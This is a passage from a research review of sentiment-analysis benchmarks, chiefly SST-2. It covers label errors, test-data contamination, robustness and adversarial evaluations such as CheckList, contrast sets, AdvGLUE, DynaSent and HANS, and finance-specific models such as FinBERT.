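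The 4.1% is for five-class labels and does not apply directly to SST-2. SST-2 leaves out sentences labelled "neutral", so a positive sentence with that label drops out, while a neutral sentence labelled "somewhat positive" stays in with a doubtful label. If 4.1% of SST-2's test labels were wrong, that would be about 75 sentences. T5 made only 46 errors, so its predictions would have had to match at least 29 of the wrong labels. Nangia and Bowman's workers also never unanimously rejected an SST-2 label, so the true share is probably below 4.1%.

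Barnes and colleagues then marked what made each of the 1,113 sentences difficult. A sentence could have several causes, and the counts include mislabelled sentences. Some of the examples come from the data, and the researchers wrote others as illustrations.

| Cause | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No sentiment | 214 | "The president will hold a talk tomorrow." |
| Mixed sentiment | 185 | "The plot was nice, but a little slow." |
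| Non-standard spelling, hashtags | 180 | "It was awesoooome." |
| A desirable feature, stated as fact | 144 | "It had a pool." |
| Idiom | 132 | "Madonna can't act a lick." |
| Negation | 97 | "It was not good." |
| Knowledge of the world | 81 | "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse." |
| Irony | 58 | "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna." |

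Nearly a third of the mixed sentences contain a "but" clause, so a system that judged each clause separately could handle them. Idioms are harder to learn because each one is rare, even in a large training set.

Barnes and colleagues compared negated sentences that the models classified correctly with negated sentences that they misclassified. The distance between the negation and the word it affects was about the same in both groups, 2.5 and 2.7 words. But the negation had no bearing on the sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. They conclude that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. Since ignoring a negation often gives the right answer, a model can score well on a test like SST without having learned how negation affects sentiment.

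Many of the difficult SST sentences would be easier with two classes. Of the 361 that remained, 75 were neutral, a class SST-2 leaves out, and 186 were labelled very positive or very negative, which SST-2 merges with the milder labels.

### Audits of other sentiment tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets of images, text and sound, including two collections of reviews but not SST. A program flagged examples for which a model, trained without that example, strongly preferred another label. Five workers then judged each flagged example, which counted as an error if fewer than three supported the original label. This process identified 725 errors (2.9%) in the IMDB test set of 25,000 film reviews. For Amazon product reviews, Northcutt and colleagues checked a sample and estimated an error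 rate of 3.9%.

The "errors" counted here include reviews on which the workers disagreed, as well as wrong labels. In 552 of the 725 IMDB cases, no answer won a majority of the workers, and only 173 had a clear replacement. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the check because some workers had answered implausibly fast. Under stricter conditions, the number of IMDB errors fell to 541, or 2.2%, of which 183 had a clear replacement. One of the reviews they list as mislabelled says the writer would "definitely" recommend the film, but it is labelled "negative". In the Amazon sample, the errors fell from 732 to 510 per 1,000 flagged reviews, which would lower the overall estimate to about 2.7%.

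About 0.7% of the labels on these film reviews are therefore clearly wrong, well below the headline figure. That rate is small compared with the 20-point differences between early and late systems on a new benchmark, but not compared with the differences between leading systems on SST-2. At the same rate, about 13 of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences would have wrong labels, and the average claimed gain is about ten sentences.

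### Wrong labels and rankings near the ceiling

Suppose that 20 SST-2 test labels are wrong. System A classifies those 20 sentences correctly, which counts as 20 errors, and misclassifies 30 others, so it has 50 counted errors and a score of 97.3%. System B matches 10 of the wrong labels, classifies the other 10 mislabelled sentences correctly, and misclassifies 36 of the remaining sentences, so it has 46 counted errors and a score of 97.5%. B ranks higher, although it misclassified 46 sentences and A only 30.

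Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared 34 image models on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking almost unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone the ranking largely reversed. The model that best matched the original labels fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and the last-placed model rose to first. Larger models had apparently learned labellers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of wrong labels rose from 2.9% to about 9%, a small model would overtake a larger one that leads it on the original test.

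Those results are for images, and they cannot show whether large language models learned the quirks of SST's raters. But the condition for a reversal is easier to meet on SST-2. When the best systems make about 50 errors each, even a dozen wrong labels are a substantial share of the difference between them.

### Test sets that still separate strong models

A test can stop being useful before any system reaches the human score. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, measured how well individual examples separate strong models, with a method that psychologists use for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each example a difficulty β, a discrimination α (how sharply it separates models) and a guessing rate γ:

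probability of a right answer = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

A model with ability 0 correctly answers a two-class example with γ = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0 75% of the time, and a model with ability 1 does so 94% of the time. The probability rises only from 99.88% at ability 3 to 99.98% at ability 4. The example therefore separates weak models well but is almost useless for separating strong ones.

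Vania and colleagues ran 18 models on 29 test sets, saving each model at five stages of training to get a wide range of ability. For every example, they calculated how steeply the probability of a correct answer still rises with ability at the level of the best model, a version of ALBERT. By this measure, MNLI, SNLI (an older entailment set) and CommitmentBank (an entailment task in SuperGLUE) did little to separate strong models. The best at separating them were Quoref (questions that require working out what a pronoun or name refers to), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

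Vania and colleagues did not include SST-2 in their 29 test sets, but one of their results is relevant to it. Among the 22 test sets with a human score, the gap between people and RoBERTa correlated only weakly (0.21) with how well the test separated strong models. The small gap between models and people on SST-2 is therefore not enough to show whether the test can still separate strong models. The flat scores after 2019 and the small number of remaining errors are more direct evidence.

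### Test data in the training text

GLUE's download leaves out all test labels, but they were private for only four tasks: CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. The creators of those datasets gave Wang and colleagues labels they had never published. SST-2's test labels were already public in the original treebank. GLUE's website allows two submissions a day, which makes it harder to tune a system to the hidden labels, but anyone can still look up SST-2's labels in the original release.

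Accidental exposure is a more realistic worry than cheating. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes leaks of a test's text from leaks of its labels, and argues that leaked evaluation labels completely invalidate an experiment. SST's text comes from a public website, so any large collection of web pages will contain some of it.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measures how much benchmark test data appears in C4, the web text Google collected to pretrain T5. C4 contains 11.0% of the SST-2 test sentences word for word, or about 200 of them. Among other GLUE tasks, the share ranges from 1.8% for QNLI's questions to 53.6% for its sentences, which come from Wikipedia. The researchers found no copies of the examples with labels attached. T5, which scored 97.5 on SST-2, was therefore pretrained on text that included those test sentences without their labels.

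According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a task's unlabelled training examples are generally not a problem in pretraining data, but they could make results misleading when a model is tested after being given few or no labelled examples. Text and labels are harder to separate for film reviews than for most tasks, because a page that quotes a review may also show its star rating. A search for exact sentences would miss that rating.

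Leaked labels could raise an SST-2 score only by a limited amount. If a model that would otherwise score 95% had memorized the labels of 11% of the test sentences, or about 200, it would correct its errors on about 5% of those, or ten sentences. That would add 0.55 points, which is tiny as a measure of ability but about equal to the average improvement claimed for a new record.

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, tested whether models use leaked labels. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled SST examples, including half of a test set, and then fine-tuned it as usual. They measured the benefit of the leak as the difference in accuracy between the test sentences the model had seen and those it had not. With 200 copies of the five-class data in a small corpus of 60 million word pieces, the benefit was almost 40 points. With 100 copies, it was 2 to 6 points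 for BERT-base and shrank as they added Wikipedia text. For BERT-large, it grew with more text, to between 2 and 4 points. The results for SST-2 followed roughly the same pattern.

A model can also remember a label without using it. In one run, BERT-base was 15 points better at filling in the labels of sentences it had seen, but this led to a gain of less than one point after fine-tuning. A hundred copies in a corpus far smaller than the 3.3 billion words that Devlin and colleagues used is an extreme level of contamination, so Magar and Schwartz's results are better evidence that exploitation is possible than of how large it is in practice.

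In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small copies of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from scratch. The model averaged 48.3% on SST-2 without leaked text, 54.9% when the SST-2 sentences were added to its training data, and 51.0% when both the sentences and their labels were added. Despite the apparent gain of 6.6 points, these results show little about SST-2, because Jiang and colleagues used the training split, in which 55.8% of the examples are positive. A program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three models.

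The effect of leaked test data tends to fade in larger training runs. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), researchers inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a model with 774 million parameters. Training on other text for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of the gain, and after enough training even 12 copies of a question could make no significant difference. Questions that the model saw early had the least effect. Magar and Schwartz, however, found that early leaks helped BERT most, partly because their learning rate fell during training, which weakened the influence of later text. The 2024 experiments, which used billions of word pieces, are closer to how developers train large models.

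### Leakage in current models

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for searching very large text collections. Its developers searched three collections for 24 widely used benchmarks and found that 12 of the benchmarks had more than trivial contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that test data usually leaks through copies of a benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the questions, and collections of fine-tuning instructions that include similar questions. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise a score.

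Companies can also receive test data directly when researchers submit it to their models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) sorts datasets that leaked to closed models into four levels of leakage. It places the SST-2 development set in the lowest level and the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with sentences altered to mislead models, in the highest. A test designed to be harder than SST-2 may therefore be more compromised than SST-2 itself.

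How much leakage inflates scores depends on when and how often it occurs. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, deliberately trained on complete test sets late in training, and the scores changed substantially. They consider leakage that intense unlikely in ordinary pretraining. However, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), researchers prompted models with a few test examples, and some models then wrote out other examples from the same test, with the answers. The paper reports that 96% of the examples in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had leaked.

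To correct for this, they recalculate each score with every leaked example marked wrong. The result is a lower limit on ability, because a model would have answered some of those examples correctly anyway. On a test where models score 97%, the correction would be almost as large as the leaked share of the test, and the true score could lie anywhere between the original and corrected scores. None of these recent studies gives a corrected score for SST-2.

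## Tests that rewrite the sentences

Even with correct labels and no leaked data, an SST-2 score doesn't show how a model gets its answers. The test sentences come from the same collection of reviews as the training sentences, so a model can classify most of them with a rule of thumb for film reviews, such as weighing pleasant words against unpleasant ones. To look for such rules, researchers change a sentence in a controlled way, work out the new version's correct label, and check whether the model's answer matches it.

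Take a positive sentence, "Sharon gives a charming performance":

| Change | New sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Sharon does not give a charming performance" | Negative |
| Swapped name | "Erin gives a charming performance" | Positive |
| Typing error | "Sharon gives a charmibg performance" | Positive |

A model that only weighs pleasant words classifies the original sentence correctly, and still does when the name is changed. It fails on the negation, because "charming" is still there, and it may fail on the typing error, because "charmibg" is not in its vocabulary. Changing the name or adding a typing error should not change the answer, so these two tests also work on text that nobody has labelled.

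### Short sentences with obvious answers

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this into a general method, CheckList, which borrows from the way software engineers test a program by its inputs and outputs alone. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses many short sentences with obvious labels. A template with blanks for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences.
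- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a different place name.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet to an airline should not make the tweet more positive.

The researchers tested sentiment products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on SST-2, where they had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. They counted an SST-2 model's answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The table lists each system's failure rate in percent.

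| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Person's name changed | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
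| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The company is Australian" (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

BERT and RoBERTa differ by 2.1 points on SST-2 but by 78 points on sentences that end with a negation. This larger gap is hard to see from SST-2 results. About 18% of SST-2's development sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, nearly the same rate as for the rest. Barnes and colleagues found that most negations in correctly classified sentences don't affect the sentiment, which may explain how a model can do well on these sentences but poorly on those that end with a negation.

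The models trained on SST-2 fail on neutral sentences because the dataset has no neutral examples to learn from. Given neutral sentences of the form "I am a black woman", BERT always predicted "negative" when the person was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and "positive" when the person was Asian or straight. The three commercial products always predicted "neutral".

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so averaging the table would make all five systems look worse than they were. Most of the sentences are about airlines, which puts models trained on film reviews at a disadvantage. Even so, the two SST-2 models did better than the commercial products on almost every test that did not call for a neutral answer. The Microsoft team had already tested its product on public benchmarks and on its own collections of negations and emojis, but it found many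 new bugs in a five-hour session with the method.

### Reviews rewritten to mean the opposite

Templates produce sentences that people wouldn't write in a review. Another approach is to edit real reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews from IMDb while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Others added scare quotes to suggest sarcasm, or recast a fact as an unmet hope, changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic".

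The researchers then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and rewritten reviews and tested them on both versions of 488 reviews. The table compares BERT with a simple classifier whose only input is which words occur in a review.

| Training reviews | Word-based: original | Word-based: rewritten | BERT: original | BERT: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
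| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the word-based classifier did no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Those associations hold in the collection, but the editors left such words unchanged, so in the rewritten reviews the words pointed to the wrong label. BERT lost only 5 points, perhaps because it was pretrained on a much wider range of text.

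Training on a mix of original and rewritten reviews closed most of the gap. In a training set of 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with rewritten ones lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on rewritten ones. It also raised BERT's accuracy on tweets from 79.3 to 82.9 and on Amazon product reviews from 80.0 to 85.1. A copy of BERT trained to tell rewritten reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, so part of the gain on rewritten reviews may come from learning the editors' habits. Those habits cannot explain the gains on tweets and product reviews.

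For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers rather than crowdworkers edited examples from ten datasets. A contrast set is a test example plus one or more slightly altered versions, which usually have a different correct label. For IMDb, three people spent about 70 hours rewriting the same 488 test reviews and 100 others. In one review, they changed a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" to one who was "extremely amused" and "quite happy".

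BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the rewritten ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so the new versions were not harder for people to judge. The editing reversed every label, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one right. BERT got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the remaining 22.2%, so it almost never got both wrong and must have given the same answer twice for about one review in five.

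The size of the drop depends on who edits the reviews. After training on 19,000 reviews, BERT lost 4.9 points on versions edited by crowdworkers and 9.6 points on versions of the same reviews edited by researchers. Film reviews were among the easier cases, and models lost 25.7 points on questions that require arithmetic with numbers from a paragraph. A grammar parser that scores above 95% on the standard benchmark handled both versions of a sentence correctly only 17.3% of the time.

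Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can only provide evidence against a model. A wrong answer shows that the model's boundary between positive and negative is misplaced near that review, but a right answer shows little, because the editors tried only one or two of a vast number of possible changes.

### Typing errors

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested how typing errors in SST-2's development sentences affect BERT-base, which had an accuracy of 92.9% without them. One error in the word that most affected the model's answer, identified from the model's internal calculations, cut accuracy to about 70%. An error in a randomly chosen word cut it to 86.1%, and an error in the word with the least effect cut it to 91.7%.

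BERT breaks any word missing from its vocabulary into fragments. "Inspire" is in the vocabulary, but "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", which are unrelated to inspiration. If a sentence depends on one word of praise, misspelling that word can make the model miss the sentence's meaning, even though a reader would barely notice the typo.

These figures exaggerate the harm from ordinary typos, even in the trial with random words. The procedure tried many misspellings of each word and counted a failure if any of them changed the answer. With ten errors in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%, which is well below chance and could only result from a search for damaging errors.

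Kumar, Makhija and Gupta were building a system to screen job applicants over WhatsApp, where typing errors are common. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), they replaced randomly chosen characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. BERT's F1 score on SST-2 was 0.89 on clean text, 0.86 with 2.5% of characters wrong, 0.80 with 5% and 0.70 with 10%. At 5%, a sentence of 100 characters has five errors, which is careless typing even on a phone. The training data contained errors as well as the test data, so the model also had less to learn from. This is the more realistic experiment for a company that trains on its own messy text, but only a rough guide for one that downloads a model trained on clean SST-2.

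### Sentences selected to defeat a model

Adversarial tests consist of sentences chosen because a particular model would get them wrong. The editors of the film reviews did not look for such sentences, so scores on the two kinds of test mean different things.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Most are programs that alter a sentence until a model changes its answer. One replaces important words with near-synonyms, another adds misspellings such as "fo01ish", and others rearrange the grammar or append a random web address. The researchers attacked copies of BERT and RoBERTa and kept an altered sentence only if it fooled the other models as well as the one it was made to fool. Five crowdworkers then labeled each remaining sentence, which stayed in the test if at least four chose the original label.

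The program that uses near-synonyms fooled the models on 95% of the SST-2 sentences that they had classified correctly, but only 9% remained after the checks. The paper's abstract attributes a rejection rate of about 90% to sentences that had changed their meaning or confused people too. But according to the main text, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the candidates, mainly because they fooled only one model or changed too many words. People judged the rest and rejected more than half. The success rates that developers of such attacks advertise therefore reveal little about a model's weaknesses until someone has read the altered sentences.

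On the final SST-2 portion, which has 1,420 test sentences, BERT-large scored 33.0%, RoBERTa-large 58.5%, DeBERTa-large 57.9% and the largest ALBERT 66.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%. BERT scored below chance because the test consists largely of sentences that another copy of BERT had already misclassified, so its score does not show that it is worse than chance at judging sentiment in general. On the machine-altered SST-2 sentences, an individual human annotator agreed with the majority 87% of the time.

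In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a sentiment test in rounds, each aimed at a stronger model, and included neutral sentences. The first model was RoBERTa trained on SST and four other collections of reviews. They searched Yelp reviews for sentences the model would get wrong. Half of the sentences came from one-star reviews where the model had answered "positive" or five-star reviews where it had answered "negative". Five crowdworkers labelled each sentence. For 47% of the sentences, the majority label was positive, negative or neutral and differed from the model's answer. For example, the model labelled "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" negative, but four of the five workers labelled it positive.

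For the second round, the researchers trained a new model on part of the older data plus the first round and invited crowdworkers to fool it by editing Yelp sentences. The workers succeeded about 19% of the time. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the test sentences.

| Test | People | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST with three classes | – | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Round 1 (3,600 sentences) | 88.0 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
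| Round 2 (720 sentences) | 90.0 | 56.8 | 33.3 |

The two scores of 33.3 are by design, since Potts and colleagues chose the test sentences so that the current model would do no better than guessing. The second round therefore doesn't show which of the two models is better. The first beats the second there by 23.5 points because the workers were trying to fool the second. The first model's 56.8 is more informative, because it shows that a model trained on millions of reviews was still 33 points behind people on short sentences that nobody had designed to fool it in particular. The best model the researchers had trained by publication scored 83.1 on the first round and 70.8 on the second.

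They also gave SST's development sentences to their own crowdworkers, who could answer "neutral" or "mixed" as well as "positive" or "negative". Of the 872 sentences in SST-2's development set, 726 kept their label and only seven got the opposite one. One of the seven is "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster", which is labeled negative in SST but which the new workers read as praise. The other 139, or 16%, were labeled neutral or mixed, or had no majority label. Outright errors are therefore rare in SST-2, but about one sentence in six doesn't fit well into a choice between positive and negative.

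### Shortcuts in the entailment tasks

For SNLI and MNLI, two large entailment datasets, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) uses the term "annotation artifacts" for the patterns this task leaves in the workers' sentences. For example, one SNLI sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the worker's contradiction, she "is not taking money" for her sticks, and in the neutral sentence, she sells them to provide for her family. Workers often used "not" in contradictions and added a purpose in neutral sentences.

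A model can learn these habits instead of the task. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, although the correct label depends on both. It labeled 69% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. When editors changed the first sentences so that the correct labels changed too, the classifier scored 15.4%.

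Another shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models trained on MNLI do this. It contains 30,000 pairs made from templates, and covers three versions of the shortcut:

| Assumption | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
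|---|---|---|
| Any sentence built from the same words follows | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Any unbroken string of words follows | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced |
| Any complete clause follows | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept |

In half of the pairs the second sentence does follow, and BERT got nearly all of those right. On the other half, BERT scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. It scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as with the doctors and the lawyer, and 49% on clauses with "if". Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did equally well on both halves, so they were not using BERT's shortcut.

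Where the word-matching rule applies in MNLI's training data, it gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so training does little to steer a model away from it. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, BERT did very well on HANS and scored 84.4% on MNLI instead of 84.1%. But when they left out passive examples in which the second sentence follows from the first, BERT got all such examples wrong, probably because the second sentence did not follow in any of the passive examples it had seen.

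The MNLI score gives almost no information about which copies of a model use the shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped.

GLUE has its own set for this purpose, 1,100 entailment pairs that its makers sorted by the kind of reasoning involved and left out of the overall score. In an appendix to SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compare successive systems on these pairs. Newer systems had improved on double negation but still did badly on restrictivity, which concerns whether a description narrows down the group it applies to. They did worse than guessing on sentences with "or", where neither half follows alone,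 and on sentences with words like "no", which reverse the usual direction of inference. For example, "no dogs bark" implies "no small dogs bark", but "dogs bark" does not imply "small dogs bark". GLUE's average score rose from 2018 to 2019 but did not show these differences.

### The dispute over adversarial tests

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that models score too high on standard benchmarks for the scores to be useful, but they reject adversarial tests as the remedy. A test made of sentences that current models get wrong is certain to give current models low scores. In their view this only obscures the abilities that the test should measure. They propose four criteria for a benchmark:

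1. A system that scores well on it should do the task well on the kind of text it covers.
2. Its labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. It should be large enough to detect realistic improvements.
4. It should reveal harmful social biases and give developers a reason to avoid them.

The objection fits Adversarial GLUE and DynaSent, which selected sentences based on a model's mistakes. It applies less to HANS, CheckList and the rewritten film reviews, which started from a property of language or from existing reviews. Their results can be read as evidence on a narrower question, such as whether BERT distinguishes a subject from an object when it judges entailment. Gardner and colleagues, with much the same concern as Bowman and Dahl, kept models out of the editing because involving a model can bias the test towards that model's particular faults.

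Makers of adversarial tests have tried to reduce the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to check their sentences, citing Bowman and Dahl on the need for unambiguous labels. Potts and colleagues collected natural sentences in the first round. In the second, they gave workers a real sentence to edit, because workers who wrote from scratch kept reusing tricks such as "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". They also add new rounds as models improve, which keeps scores from reaching the ceiling as they did on GLUE. But the main complaint still applies, because the test's makers fix in advance what the newest model will score at the start of each round.

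Several of these tests do worse on size, the third criterion, than the benchmarks whose weaknesses they are meant to expose. DynaSent's second round has 720 test sentences, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. There are 488 rewritten IMDb reviews, and the SST-2 part of Adversarial GLUE is smaller than SST-2's own test set. Tests this small can show a gap of 10 or 30 points between people and a model, but not which of two strong models is better.

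The models in these studies all date from 2021 or earlier. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so the failure rates above probably overstate how often they would misclassify sentences like "The food is not poor". Old adversarial tests may be unreliable for checking this because companies may have trained on them, and the SST-2 part of Adversarial GLUE is among the tests that have leaked. New test sentences would avoid that problem, and CheckList's templates make them easy to produce.

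A model's failure rate on rewritten sentences can differ from its error rate in use, because the tester decides how many sentences of each kind to include. BERT failed on 74% of sentences like the one about the pilot on a Tuesday, but a film critic may never write one. If BERT had been as accurate on the negated sentences in SST-2's development set as on the others, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Sentences like "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" may be more common in complaints to an airline, which could check by counting them in the messages it receives.

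## Sentiment models on financial and software engineering text

Banks and software teams run sentiment models on company announcements and bug reports, which differ from film reviews in vocabulary, purpose and the share of sentences that express an opinion. Researchers in both fields have tested general tools on their own kinds of text, using labels from people who know the field, and have measured how much specialised training helps.

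### Words and labels that change meaning

A program that counts pleasant and unpleasant words will score ordinary company reports as too negative, because some words that are unpleasant in everyday English are neutral in accounting. A liability, for example, is usually a drawback, but in a company report it is any sum the company owes, and a healthy firm may have many. Loughran and McDonald's 2011 paper, "When is a liability not a liability?", addressed this with a word list made for finance. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, credit the list with a substantial improvement on corporate filings. But a word list cannot handle direction, since "fell" is good news about costs and bad news about profits.

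Software developers have their own meanings for words too. To "kill" a process is to stop a program, and the word is neutral in that context. *Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Lin, Zampetti and colleagues, 2018) points out that "robust" is praise for a program but conveys little sentiment about a film. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of an Ensemble* (Uddin, Guéhéneuc and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the sentiment reverses, since "simple" is a compliment for an API (the set of commands through which one program uses another) but usually a criticism of a film.

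The labels may also measure something other than tone. The Financial PhraseBank, the most widely used test of financial sentiment, has about 4,845 sentences from financial news. According to *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019), sixteen people with a background in finance or business labelled them by how they thought the information might affect the company's share price, whereas the SST workers judged the tone of the words. One PhraseBank sentence reports a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros, compared with an earlier loss of 2.2 million. It is labelled "positive" because the loss shrank, but a reader with no knowledge of business might notice only that the company lost money both times.

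PhraseBank's annotators all agreed on only 2,262 of the sentences, or 47%. They agreed 98.7% of the time when the choice was between positive and negative, but 75.2% of the time when it was between positive and neutral. Companies often describe themselves favorably, and this "company glitter" is hard to tell from real good news.

In software engineering, "negative" means different things in different datasets. Lin and colleagues labelled "I am not able to deploy my App Engine project locally" as negative, though it only reports a problem. They also used a dataset of comments from Jira, a bug and task tracker, which other researchers had labelled with emotions. Lin and colleagues counted love and joy as positive, and anger and sadness as negative. A calm report of a crash would be negative under the first scheme but not the second.

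### General and financial pretraining

To test whether reading financial news would help BERT judge the sentiment of financial sentences, Araci pretrained BERT-base further on about 29 million words of Reuters articles from 2008 to 2010, then fine-tuned it on PhraseBank. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting model, FinBERT, with that of other models, in percent. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, and ULMFiT is a pretrained LSTM.

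| Model | Pretraining | All sentences | Sentences with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Fixed word representations | 71 | 81 |
| LSTM with ELMo | General text | 75 | 84 |
| ULMFiT | General and financial text | 83 | 93 |
| BERT | General text | 85 | 96 |
| FinBERT | General and financial text | 86 | 97 |

FinBERT set a record on PhraseBank, but plain BERT would have set one too. Plain BERT scored 14 points higher than the LSTM, and financial pretraining added one more point, or about 48 sentences. Since the scores are rounded to whole points, the real gain could be anywhere between almost nothing and two points. Araci's preferred explanation for the small gain is that plain BERT had little room to improve, since it already scored 96% on the sentences all annotators agreed on. Araci adds that a test on another financial dataset would be needed to settle the question.

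A year later, Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) ran such tests in *FinBERT*. Their model has the same name as Araci's but was trained on 4.9 billion word pieces of financial text, more than a hundred times as much. The text came from company reports, transcripts of calls between executives and investors, and financial analysts' reports. The tests used three datasets: PhraseBank, AnalystTone (sentences from analysts' reports) and FiQA (news statements and short social-media messages, which they sorted into two classes). The researchers split each dataset at random ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averaged the accuracies. All the models in the table ignore capitalization.

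| Dataset | Sentences | BERT | BERT with further financial pretraining | New model with a financial vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 4,840 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| AnalystTone | 10,000 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| FiQA | 1,111 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 84.4 |

Training on financial text raised scores on all three datasets by 3 to 7 points. The model in the last column uses a vocabulary of word pieces drawn from financial text, which shares only 41% of its entries with BERT's. The different vocabulary seems to matter little except on FiQA, but its effect is hard to isolate because Yang and colleagues also trained this model from scratch and for four times as many steps as the other financial model.

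The size of the gain also depends on which BERT is the baseline. On PhraseBank, the version that distinguishes capital letters scored 75.5, 8 points below the version that ignores them. Yang and colleagues report that their FinBERT improved on the first by 15.4% and on the second by 4.4%, and the larger figure is due more to the weak baseline than to training on financial text. Araci's FinBERT scored 86 on PhraseBank and Yang's scored 87.2, though the test sentences differed. Araci's gain looks smaller mainly because Araci's plain BERT scored higher.

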